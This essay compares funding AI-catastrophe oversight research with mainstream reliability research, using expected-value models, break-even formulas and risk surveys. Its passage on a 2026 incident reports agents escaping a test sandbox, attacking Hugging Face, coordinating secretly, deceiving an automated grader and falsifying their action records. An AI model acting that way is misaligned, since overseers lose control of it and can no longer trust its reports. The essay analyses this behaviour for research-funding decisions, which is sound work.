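A *hedge* is spending that is useful in the situations where the main bet fails. Supporters of diffusion often describe it as insurance. Nobody knows how AI might cause a catastrophe, so they want funders to support many kinds of research in case the favourite kind turns out to be useless. But variety alone isn't enough to make a portfolio a hedge, because two very different projects can fail for the same reason.

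*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, an essay on how donors should invest their savings, gives the example of a bread-maker whose only cost is wheat and whose profit margin is 10%. If wheat becomes 5% more expensive, the company loses about half its profit, so it buys wheat futures, contracts that gain value when the price of wheat rises. Shares in a shoe factory would diversify its finances but wouldn't protect it from expensive wheat.

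The essay mainly argues that donors who fear rapid AI progress usually should not buy shares that would rise with it. Such a hedge makes sense only if the shares do much better than usual when AI advances quickly and money is also far more useful then. The correlation with progress on AI benchmarks was only 0.17 for semiconductor shares, which looked like an obvious candidate, and 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

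A research funder can apply the same test. If the main bet is the oversight team, it could fail in several ways, and the fracture detector would help with very few of them:

- AI may never have been a serious threat to human survival. The detector still helps patients, which makes it a hedge for someone who wants to do good of any kind. But that donor should compare it with malaria prevention and every other good cause.
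- Catastrophe may come from ordinary errors, for instance when an AI system running a power grid meets conditions that its training didn't cover. Research on reliability could pay off here, although a project on power grids would be a better choice than one on medical scans.
- AI systems may turn against their overseers, and the team's oversight method may not work on them. The detector is no help. Research on AI control might be.
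- Dangerous systems may arrive before either team has any results.

For a donor who cares only about catastrophe, mainstream research is therefore a hedge mainly against the possibility that ordinary errors will cause one.

### Variety within frontier-risk research

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that research teams should work from different assumptions, because nobody knew what designs, algorithms or objectives advanced AI would have. She wanted at least some of those assumptions to be right. People sometimes cite her argument in support of broad funding, but she was arguing for this narrower kind of variety.

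One of these assumptions is about how closely future systems will resemble current ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance run experiments on current models, while those who don't are more likely to work from first principles. Researchers also disagree about whether to define a goal explicitly or have a system learn it from human feedback, and about whether a single agent would be safer than a collection of parts that check one another.

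Krakovna thought research was worthwhile if it covered reasonable assumptions that other groups had neglected. She defended the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a theoretical group, on these grounds. Its research was controversial, but nobody else was working from the same combination of assumptions.

All her examples are about the safety of advanced general AI, and her criterion counts against most mainstream grants. Thousands of researchers already assume that AI systems will fail by making mistakes on unfamiliar data, so another team with the same assumption adds little coverage. She comes closest to endorsing diffusion when she praises the Future of Life Institute's grants for bringing in researchers with different backgrounds. She also mentions screening proposals for quality and then choosing among them by lottery, which would keep grantmakers' assumptions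 from deciding everything.

In hindsight, her list of neglected assumptions looks incomplete, because it left out the assumption that general-purpose AI would grow out of programs trained to predict text. Yet one of her examples of learning from human feedback, a system that learned to do a backflip, used the same basic approach that OpenAI later applied to GPT-3. A varied portfolio can prove useful for reasons its designers didn't foresee, but only if someone included the right research.

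### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy had a different reason for spreading its money. In *Worldview Diversification*, its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) explained why it supported causes as far apart as farm animal welfare and AI risk. He defined a *worldview* as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. For example, if a year of a hen's life matters a tenth as much as a year of a person's, his figures imply that campaigns against cages do about a thousand times as much good per dollar as one of the best malaria charities, but the campaigns do no good if hens don't matter at all.

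Karnofsky's argument for diversifying depends on uncertainty about which worldview is best, together with steeply diminishing returns. He guessed that beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much to a cause would achieve only about twice as much. He was not arguing for caution. A foundation that backs the wrong cause merely fails to do good, whereas an investor who puts everything into one company can go bankrupt, so he thought a foundation should aim for the most good on average and accept the risk of achieving nothing.

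He imagined choosing between ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 in the best one, and spending ten times as much on a worldview only doubles the good achieved. Spreading the money evenly then achieves 9 + 5 = 14 units, while putting all of it into the best worldview achieves 5 × 2 = 10.

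Much of this advantage comes from having nine good alternatives. With only two options, one five times as good as the other, an even split achieves 6 units, while putting everything into the better one achieves about 6.2, if returns diminish at the same rate throughout. A funder choosing between frontier-risk and mainstream research is closer to the two-option case. Karnofsky also didn't apply his argument to people who are highly confident in one cause, or to donors who give $100,000 a year or less. He thought it failed if one option was better by orders of magnitude.

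Coefficient Giving's current explanation, *Worldview Diversification*, gives more weight to moral disagreement. There may be no common scale for comparing a hen's suffering with a person's, so the foundation divides money between worldviews partly according to how credible it finds each one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the dispute about diffusion. Deaths count the same whether an AI system causes them by mistake or on purpose, so a donor can compare the two kinds of research on a single scale.

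Coefficient Giving also already has a hedge against the possibility that AI risk is exaggerated, because its malaria work will save lives whether or not AI is dangerous. Funding fracture detectors from the AI budget would add a second hedge against the same possibility, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be better than the malaria work.

Karnofsky's most useful point for supporters of diffusion may be about *option value*, the benefit of being able to change course later. A foundation with staff who know a field can expand there quickly if new evidence favours it. A frontier-risk funder could get some of this benefit from a small mainstream programme, much as Open Philanthropy got to read NSF's proposals and reviews. But keeping up with a field doesn't require a large share of the budget.

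### A two-world example

*Model uncertainty* is doubt about which account of AI catastrophe is correct. It differs from doubt about a number within one account, such as how many years remain before AI can do its own research. A simple example shows how model uncertainty should affect spending.

In world A, AI catastrophes are larger versions of today's failures. A system that controls something important makes a mistake, and the result is mass death. In world B, AI systems act against their overseers. Let a dollar of frontier-risk research in world B reduce catastrophic risk by 1 unit. The other values are illustrative too:

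| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk dollar | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mainstream dollar | 0.6 | 0.05 |

A dollar spent on frontier risk has some value in world A because better tests and monitors also catch mistakes. A dollar spent on mainstream research has a little value in world B because methods such as linear probes can be adapted to look for misbehaviour. The figure of 0.6 is too high for the fracture detector, which couldn't cause mass death however badly it failed. It fits research on power grids better.

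If *p* is the probability that world A is the right account, a frontier-risk dollar achieves on average

0.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.8*p*,

and a mainstream dollar achieves

0.6*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.55*p*.

The two are equal when *p* = 0.95/1.35, or about 70%. If every dollar achieves as much as the one before, a donor should put everything into frontier-risk research below that point and everything into mainstream research above it. When *p* is 50%, the averages are 0.6 for frontier-risk research and 0.325 for mainstream research, so mainstream research gets nothing, even though the donor thinks it is as likely as not to be the better choice.

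Now let returns diminish, so that four times the money achieves only twice as much. If a donor at even odds spends a share *m* on mainstream research, the total is

0.6√(1 − *m*) + 0.325√*m*.

This is largest when *m*/(1 − *m*) = (0.325/0.6)² ≈ 0.29, so *m* is about 23%. The mixed budget averages 0.68, compared with 0.60 for frontier-risk research alone. It achieves 0.46 instead of 0.20 in world A, and 0.90 instead of 1.00 in world B.

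People want a hedge to gain a lot where the main bet does badly and lose only a little where it does well, as this split does. But the 23% share in the example comes entirely from diminishing returns, not from caution on the donor's part. It would still be the best share if the two kinds of research were certain to be worth 0.6 and 0.325. Uncertainty matters only because it determines those averages.

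The table shows how the best mainstream share changes with the odds. The last column assumes more steeply diminishing returns, using Karnofsky's estimate that ten times the money achieves twice as much, although his estimate was for whole causes.

| Probability of world A | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Karnofsky's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| 25% | 0% | 5% | 11% |
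| 50% | 0% | 23% | 29% |
| 75% | 100% | 57% | 55% |
| 90% | 100% | 79% | 72% |

A cautious donor might choose the split with the highest guaranteed result, whichever world is real. With constant returns, that split puts 59% into mainstream research and achieves about 0.44 in both worlds. At even odds, this is more than a quarter below the 0.60 that frontier-risk research alone would achieve on average.

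It is hard to see why someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should accept a worse average result in exchange for less variation. The overall probability of catastrophe is already an average across the two worlds, weighted by how likely each one is, so a donor who wants to minimize it should care about the average result of the research and not about how much the result varies. This holds even though humanity, unlike a foundation, can suffer something like bankruptcy.

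### When other funders already supply the hedge

The 23% is the best share for everyone's spending combined. A single funder has to subtract what others already spend.

If a frontier-risk fund has $100 million and nobody else funds frontier-risk or mainstream research, it should spend $23 million on mainstream research. If others spend $20 million on mainstream research but still nothing on frontier-risk research, the best mainstream total rises to $27 million, so the fund should add $7 million. Once others spend about $29 million on mainstream research, the fund should add nothing.

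Others almost certainly spend proportionally more than that on mainstream research. The illustrative version of Leech's model had 4,500 academics working on the safety of existing systems, about three times the estimated 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety in 2026. If mainstream spending is three times frontier-risk spending, a frontier-risk fund should add to mainstream research only if world A is more than 87% likely. If world A is 50% likely, the fund's next dollar would do less than a third as much good in mainstream research as in frontier-risk research.

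Square-root returns also overstate the value of small programmes. They make the first dollar spent on anything look enormously productive, so under the formula every project with any value gets some money. But other funders spent those first dollars on mainstream research long ago.

One exception is that companies and agencies pay for the reliability they need, which may not be the reliability that would prevent a catastrophe in world A. Hospitals have a reason to pay for better fracture detectors, but perhaps nobody has enough reason to study how an AI-controlled power grid could fail once in fifty years. A frontier-risk funder who finds such a gap should treat it as a separate line of research with its own first dollars. The NSF programme's project on power systems in rare events has a better claim to be a hedge than most of the programme's other projects.

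A funder can also leave some of the diversifying to others. *We need unhobbled donors*, a forum post about small donors, argues that a varied set of funders can hedge against the field's dominant strategy being wrong, even if each backs a single theory. This works only if the funders disagree, and if most of them take advice from the same few grantmakers, they will probably make the same mistakes.

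### Resilience

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would reject any calculation that begins with the probability of world A. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they object, much as Müller and Spielkamp do, that such estimates are only personal judgements, and add that the estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

They recommend *resilience*, meaning steps taken now to make unexpected harm less likely or less severe. Policymakers should prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least do no damage, if their main assumptions are wrong. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. The two call these "no regret" policies because they would be useful whatever happens with AI.

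Some measures don't work as hedges because they reduce one risk but increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly released models because they fear concentrated power, but they accept that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands has the opposite drawback, because it concentrates power. They therefore doubt that compromise on regulation will work. Research funding doesn't involve this trade-off, since paying for one project doesn't make another less safe, and they call compromise on funding "healthy".

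In the two-world example, a resilience project might achieve 0.5 in both worlds. With constant returns, frontier-risk research would be best if the chance of world A were below 62.5%, mainstream research would be best above about 82%, and resilience would be best in between. Resilience would also guarantee the cautious donor 0.5, compared with 0.44 from the mixture. So a donor who wants insurance should look for projects that work in both worlds before combining projects that each work in one.

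A funder could still regret a "no regret" measure, because money spent on an early warning system can't also pay for the oversight team. Most of the measures on the list also have little to do with mainstream trustworthy-AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor most want research on questions such as how criminals and other hostile groups actually use AI, and a better fracture detector wouldn't answer any of them.

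Their more recent essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), is more specific and recommends AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They note that tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and are freely available, yet have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. The essay is about people misusing AI, but a well-defended power grid would also be harder for a misaligned system to attack, so this kind of work could plausibly help in world B.

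Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about misalignment itself. They call it by far the most speculative of the catastrophic risks they discuss, because the true risk might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labelling risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because a 2% chance of impact was an excellent reason to keep measuring when measurement could settle the question. By the same reasoning, people who think misalignment may pose no risk should want research that could show whether they are right.

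### Which world is nearer?

*p* matters in the two-world example, but there isn't much evidence about it. It is separate from the overall probability of catastrophe, because two people could agree on how likely catastrophe is and disagree about its cause.

Safety researchers disagree. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned system takes control (world B), and two explicitly rejected it. One of those two, Alex Turner, said language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people want, and thought an AI would take over only if a person asked it to.

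Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%, but the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems used in banking and law would fail to follow social and legal rules, and that people would stop trusting those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run. Hadfield's scenario is perhaps the strongest case for mainstream research, because ordinary unreliability could cause a loss of trust. Neither kind of technical research would do much about inequality. Adding a third world in which both are worthless would lower the expected value of all AI safety research, but it wouldn't change the best division of money between them.

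McLean warns that the sample isn't representative. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The people who didn't mention a takeover may still have believed in one. So seven out of 17 isn't an estimate of the probability of world B, but it suggests that even specialists shouldn't be very confident about either world.

There is more agreement about what to fund. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that research on scalable oversight, interpretability and the monitoring of models' written reasoning was important. So the best-known sceptics of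 world B support much of the frontier-risk agenda, presumably because they think it has value in world A too. If that value were 0.4 instead of 0.2, then with constant returns mainstream research would do better only if world A were more than about 83% likely.

Since then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

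Some of what went wrong fits world A, because it came from ordinary failures of security and management. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the barriers between them and the internet failed. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and acknowledges in its report that it could have responded earlier to some of the signs.

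Even so, they are a weak argument for mainstream research as funders have usually defined it. Research on fairness and explainability would not have kept the agents isolated, and NSF's 2023 call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Better network security would have helped, but network security is a large field with its own customers and budgets.

The agents' behaviour looks more like world B. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. They were mainly trying to learn how an automated program would score their work so that they could deceive it. Some also falsified parts of the records of their actions, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

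However, the investigators found no sign that the agents falsified records to deceive people. The agents were trying to get a passing score, a much smaller aim than taking control of anything. The investigation covered only about a week of activity, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices.

Cotra (2026) takes a darker view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also noted that the agents' falsified records were the ones people might use to check on them.

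A simpler explanation, suggested by a reader, is that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explains much of the behaviour, but it fits badly with the agents that gave up their own chances in order to help others. It also isn't very reassuring, because a system that deceives its overseers to finish a task is still acting against them.

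The incident should change a funding decision more if it was much likelier in world B than in world A. A donor who starts from even odds and thinks it was twice as likely in world B should lower the probability of world A from 50% to 33%. With square-root returns, that reduces the best mainstream share from 23% to 9%. Someone who accepts the reader's explanation might think the incident was 1.2 times as likely in world B, which gives a 45% probability of world A and a mainstream share of 18%.

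More detailed investigations could narrow this range. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigators to establish, including whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. If OpenAI traced the cheating to a few badly designed tasks and fixing them stopped it, that would be evidence for world A. If the agents kept cheating but got better at hiding it, even a 9% share for mainstream research would probably be too high.

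## At what estimates of risk is each position reasonable?

The two-world example did not specify how likely an AI catastrophe is. The *break-even risk* is the probability of catastrophe at which the oversight grant and the fracture-detector grant do equal good. Calculating it requires four other numbers, and people disagree about some of them even more than about the probability of catastrophe.

### The break-even formula

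From here on, *p* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes the grant. Let *f* be the fraction of that probability that the oversight grant would remove, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe in dollars. The oversight grant is then worth

*p* × *f* × *L*.

The detector has an ordinary benefit *b*, mainly better care for patients. It also reduces catastrophic risk by *t* times as much as the oversight grant, where *t* is the transfer rate, so its total value is

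*b* + *t* × *p* × *f* × *L*.

Setting the two values equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even risk:

*p* = *b* / ((1 − *t*) × *f* × *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that each grant costs $10 million, *b* is $30 million, *L* is $1,000 trillion, and *f* is 0.001%. If catastrophe were certain, the oversight grant would be worth $10 billion, so at a *p* of 1% it is worth $100 million. With a transfer rate of 0.2, the break-even risk is $30 million divided by $8 billion, or 0.375%. At that risk, each grant is worth $37.5 million. At any higher risk, the donor should choose oversight.

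The table gives the break-even risk for other values. "Never" means that the detector would be the better choice even if catastrophe were certain.

| Transfer rate | *f* = 0.001% | *f* = 0.0001% | *f* = 0.00001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.375% | 3.75% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 6% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 30% | Never |

If oversight research is a hundred times less effective, the break-even risk at a transfer rate of 0.2 rises from 0.375% to 37.5%. Many people who are seriously worried about AI would then have to prefer the detector.

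The transfer rate matters less until it gets close to 1. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 only doubles the break-even risk, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. At a rate of 1 or more there is no break-even risk, because the detector reduces the danger at least as much as oversight research and also helps patients. Little of the evidence on mainstream methods suggests a rate that high, so for most projects the answer depends mainly on *f*.

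Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will tend to have a high *p* and a low *f*, because that difficulty makes catastrophe more likely and research less likely to prevent it. Suppose one donor puts *p* at 90% but *f* at only 0.000001%. Oversight is then worth $9 million and the detector about $32 million, so this donor should fund the detector. Another donor puts *p* at 1% and *f* at 0.001%, which makes oversight worth $100 million and the detector $50 million. This donor should fund oversight, despite thinking catastrophe much less likely.

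### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the 169 participants were either specialists or *superforecasters*, people with good records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. They worked in teams and explained their reasoning in writing. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

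In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 1,321 people answered that version of the question.

Two newer expert panels considered different outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

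| Date | Who answered | Outcome | By | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI specialists | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 2022 | AI specialists | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
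| Late 2025 | Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Mid-2026 | Experts, assuming slow AI progress | An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Mid-2026 | Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |

The tournament's two estimates of extinction risk happen to almost match two of the break-even risks in the example. At a transfer rate of 0.2, a donor who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% has almost no reason to prefer either grant. A donor who accepts the specialists' 3% should strongly prefer oversight, which is worth $300 million, compared with $90 million for the detector. But at a transfer rate of 0.9, the donor who accepts 3% has no reason to prefer either grant.

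Earlier estimates varied even more. Participants in a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe within a century at 10%, multiplying a 50% chance of AGI by a 20% chance that it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith first estimated 5% by 2070, then raised it to more than 10%. Hadshar also lists one estimate of 0.0005% for extinction by 2120.

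Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how catastrophe is defined. For the 21.5% estimate from Saeri and colleagues, 1 million deaths are enough. The 1% that experts in the 2026 survey gave for a catastrophe by 2030 in the rapid scenario refers to the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also accepted financial losses and damage to democracy as catastrophes. Their experts gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, at least a 5% chance of reaching that level even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A supporter of mainstream research could reasonably cite this result, but not in a calculation that assumes a loss of $1,000 trillion.

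Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked other researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. That is twice the median for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. People who saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

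The choice of respondents can make as much difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard University event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked. People who think the risk is high are presumably more likely to attend such an event. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers add little independent evidence, because the models learned from text written by people who were already debating the risk.

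It is hard to know which forecasters to trust. In the tournament, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI specialists, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another's views. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds after discussion.

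On the other side, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is a reason to take their views on the pace of AI seriously, but they could predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about extinction.

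Experts have also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The forecasts of rapid progress therefore probably deserve more weight than those of slow progress.

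None of this gives a donor a precise *p*. I think any estimate from about 0.4% to 10% for mass death or extinction from AI this century is easy to defend, and some people have reasons for estimates outside that range. With a transfer rate of 0.2 and the example's other inputs, nearly all of the 0.4% to 10% range favours oversight.

### How much can the money achieve?

Estimates of *f* are much rarer than estimates of *p*, and they vary more. Most are really estimates of *p* × *f*, the number of percentage points by which a grant lowers the risk. Donors often express this as a price per *basis point*, a hundredth of a percentage point.

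The forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed three such prices in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before publishing it:

- A donor should be eager to pay about $5.4 million per basis point. Sempere got this figure by imagining that people who want to reduce existential risk spend all their money, which he put at $3–15 billion, and eliminate a total risk of 7–30%.
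- Technical AI safety research costs a median of $26.7 million per basis point, so a project that costs more than this is a worse buy than ordinary safety research.
- A donor should reject anything that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point. This is the price of an imaginary project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero.

At a *p* of 10%, the oversight grant in the example lowers the risk by one in a million for $10 million, or $1 billion per basis point. It passes Sempere's weakest test but costs about 37 times his benchmark for technical safety research. If oversight research met that benchmark, *f* would be about 0.037%, and the break-even risk at a transfer rate of 0.2 would be 0.01%, low enough that even many optimists would have to choose oversight.

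But the benchmark depends on a guess that the whole AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Sempere also had to guess the community's size and how long its members had worked in it. The resulting distribution is so skewed that its mean, about $94 billion per basis point of risk reduced, is more than three thousand times its median. The benchmark also describes the average effect of past spending rather than the effect of an additional dollar.

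A model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones implies a much lower *f*. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he asks what share of national income people should give up to avoid being killed by AI. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which can't be removed at any level of spending. Spending a whole year's national income would remove 50% of the other half. The baseline also values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

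Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade. The share is this high because avoiding a 1% risk of losing a life valued at $10 million is worth $100,000, which is more than the average annual income per person of about $85,000. Most variations on the baseline also justify large budgets. Halving either the risk or the value of a life reduces the best share to 8.3%.

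The answer can also be zero. Jones shows that spending nothing is best, approximately, when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

Here *ξ* is the share of removable risk that a year's income would remove, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of income. At the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were one-fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, and in either case the best budget would be zero. When Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them.

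American national income is roughly $28 trillion a year, so $10 million is about 0.000036% of it. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, that sum would remove about 0.000012% of the total risk. With this as *f*, the example's *L* and a transfer rate of 0.2, the break-even risk is about 30%. That estimate is probably too high, because Jones chose his baseline to study enormous budgets, and the first few million dollars spent on a neglected problem should reduce risk by much more per dollar.

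At a *p* of 10%, the values of *f* implied by Sempere's benchmark and Jones's baseline differ by a factor of about 3,000. Estimates of extinction risk from the tournament's superforecasters and AI specialists differed by only a factor of eight. A donor's time is therefore probably better spent refining an estimate of *f* than of *p*.

### Which catastrophe, and who counts?

*L* depends on who dies and whose deaths the donor counts. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of less than 9 billion. They count only American lives and value each at $7 million, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses. They calculate that reducing the risk of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.27 trillion, which implies that the disaster itself would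 be a loss of about $1,270 trillion. The example's figure of $1,000 trillion is a little lower.

The table keeps *f* at 0.001% and the transfer rate at 0.2, and values every death at $7 million.

| Loss | *L* in dollars | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Damage of $100 billion | 0.1 trillion | Never |
| One million deaths | 7 trillion | 54% |
| One American in ten | 231 trillion | 1.6% |
| Five Americans in nine | 1,270 trillion | 0.3% |
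| Everyone now alive | 56,000 trillion | 0.007% |

A donor who mainly fears disasters of the size in the first two rows should usually prefer mainstream research. Such disasters are quite likely. In the mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents most often expected such events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Research on reliable power grids would directly address infrastructure errors, so it could easily have a transfer rate above 1 for this kind of disaster, whatever its rate for human extinction.

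The third row is close to the same survey's definition of a catastrophe. Experts gave such a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 in the slow scenario, which is below the break-even risk of 1.6%, and a 5% chance in the rapid scenario, which is well above it. Two donors who agree about everything except the speed of AI progress could therefore choose different grants.

None of these values applies to a permanent loss of human control in which most people survive. A donor who fears that outcome has to decide how bad it would be, and economists' estimates of the value of a life are little help.

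Counting future people makes *L* larger. Jones tries a modest version of this, in which people care about one future generation the size of the present population. This triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises the best share of national income from 15.8% to 29.5%. In the example, tripling *L* reduces the break-even risk from 0.375% to 0.125%.

A donor who counts all the people who might ever live could multiply *L* by a million or more. The ordinary benefit *b* then hardly matters, and the choice depends almost entirely on whether the transfer rate is above or below 1. At almost any *p*, this donor should oppose funding the detector if its rate is 0.9 and support it if its rate is 1.1. They should also care much more about extinction than about a disaster from which humanity recovers. In the tournament, superforecasters thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was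 more than five times as likely as extinction.

### When would it happen?

Earlier AGI raises *p* but can lower *f*. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey gave a median estimate of 0.225% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When they were asked to assume AGI by 2070, the median rose to 1%. Some of their optimism therefore came from doubting that AGI would arrive soon.

In spring 2026 the median expert thought there was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Assuming AGI does arrive, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of arrival by 2039. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. If these dates are right, slow research could still produce useful results in time.

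In the rapid-scenario forecasts, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. About nine-tenths of the risk through 2100 therefore comes after 2030, and half comes after 2050. These fractions are approximate because the forecasts are medians of separate answers, and subtracting one median from another isn't exact. If the oversight team has useful results in 2030, it can affect about nine-tenths of the risk, compared with only half for the detector's methods if they take until 2050 to reach frontier systems.

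With an original transfer rate of 0.2, these delays leave the break-even risk at 0.375%. The oversight grant loses a tenth of its value against catastrophe, while the detector loses half of a much smaller value. Delay makes a big difference only when it also removes most of the oversight project's value. If 95% of the risk came before either team had results, *f* would be a twentieth as large and the break-even risk would rise to 7.5%. But a donor who expects catastrophe that soon may well have a *p* above 7.5%, and would then still choose oversight.

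Discounting future benefits has a smaller effect. Shulman and Thornley use the highest rate that US regulators normally apply, 7% a year, and assume all the benefit comes after ten years. That roughly halves the value of preventing a catastrophe, which roughly doubles the break-even risk.

### What a government should pay, and what a donor should

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any concern for future generations. They propose that the US spend up to $400 billion over a decade on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. If this spending reduced the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth at least $646 billion after discounting. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive.

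The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, which means preventing a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds like ours. Shulman and Thornley offer this as a low estimate and think 0.5 is more accurate. They don't break it down by type of disaster. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the calculation could still favor the measures as a whole even if all the AI spending were useless.

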